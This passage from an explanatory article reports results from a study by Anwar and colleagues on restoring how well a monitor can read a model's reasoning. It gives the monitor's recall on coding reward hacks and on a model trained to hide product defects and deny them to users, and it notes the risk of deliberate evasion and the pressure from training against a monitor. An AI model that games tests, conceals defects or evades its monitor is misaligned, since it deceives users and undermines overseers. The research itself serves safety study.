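Without the constraint, recall is highest and the fewest hacks go undetected, but false alarms outnumber detected hacks by about three to one. The policy also solved only 21 percent of the problems, down from 49 percent with the constraint. The unconstrained version still has the higher g-mean² score, 0.44 to 0.36, which shows why a developer should look at recall and the false-positive rate separately.

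Missed hacks fell from 851 to 167 per 1,000 answers, mostly because the constrained policy hacked less. If recall had stayed at 1.4 percent, they would still have fallen to 262. Anwar and colleagues also swapped reasoning between the old and new policies. The improvement came mainly from the new reasoning, which the old policy could already turn into correct code.

The results were better for a model that had learned to hide product defects after training on documents about monitoring. The share of responses that denied a real defect fell from 56 to 25 percent, and the monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose from 40 to 93 percent. Rewarding longer reasoning left recall at about 39 percent.

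Even after the constrained repair, the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the coding hacks. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to learn whether the gains survive more training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If a developer repairs a model and then resumes training with the same monitor in the reward, the pressure that damaged the model's reasoning returns.
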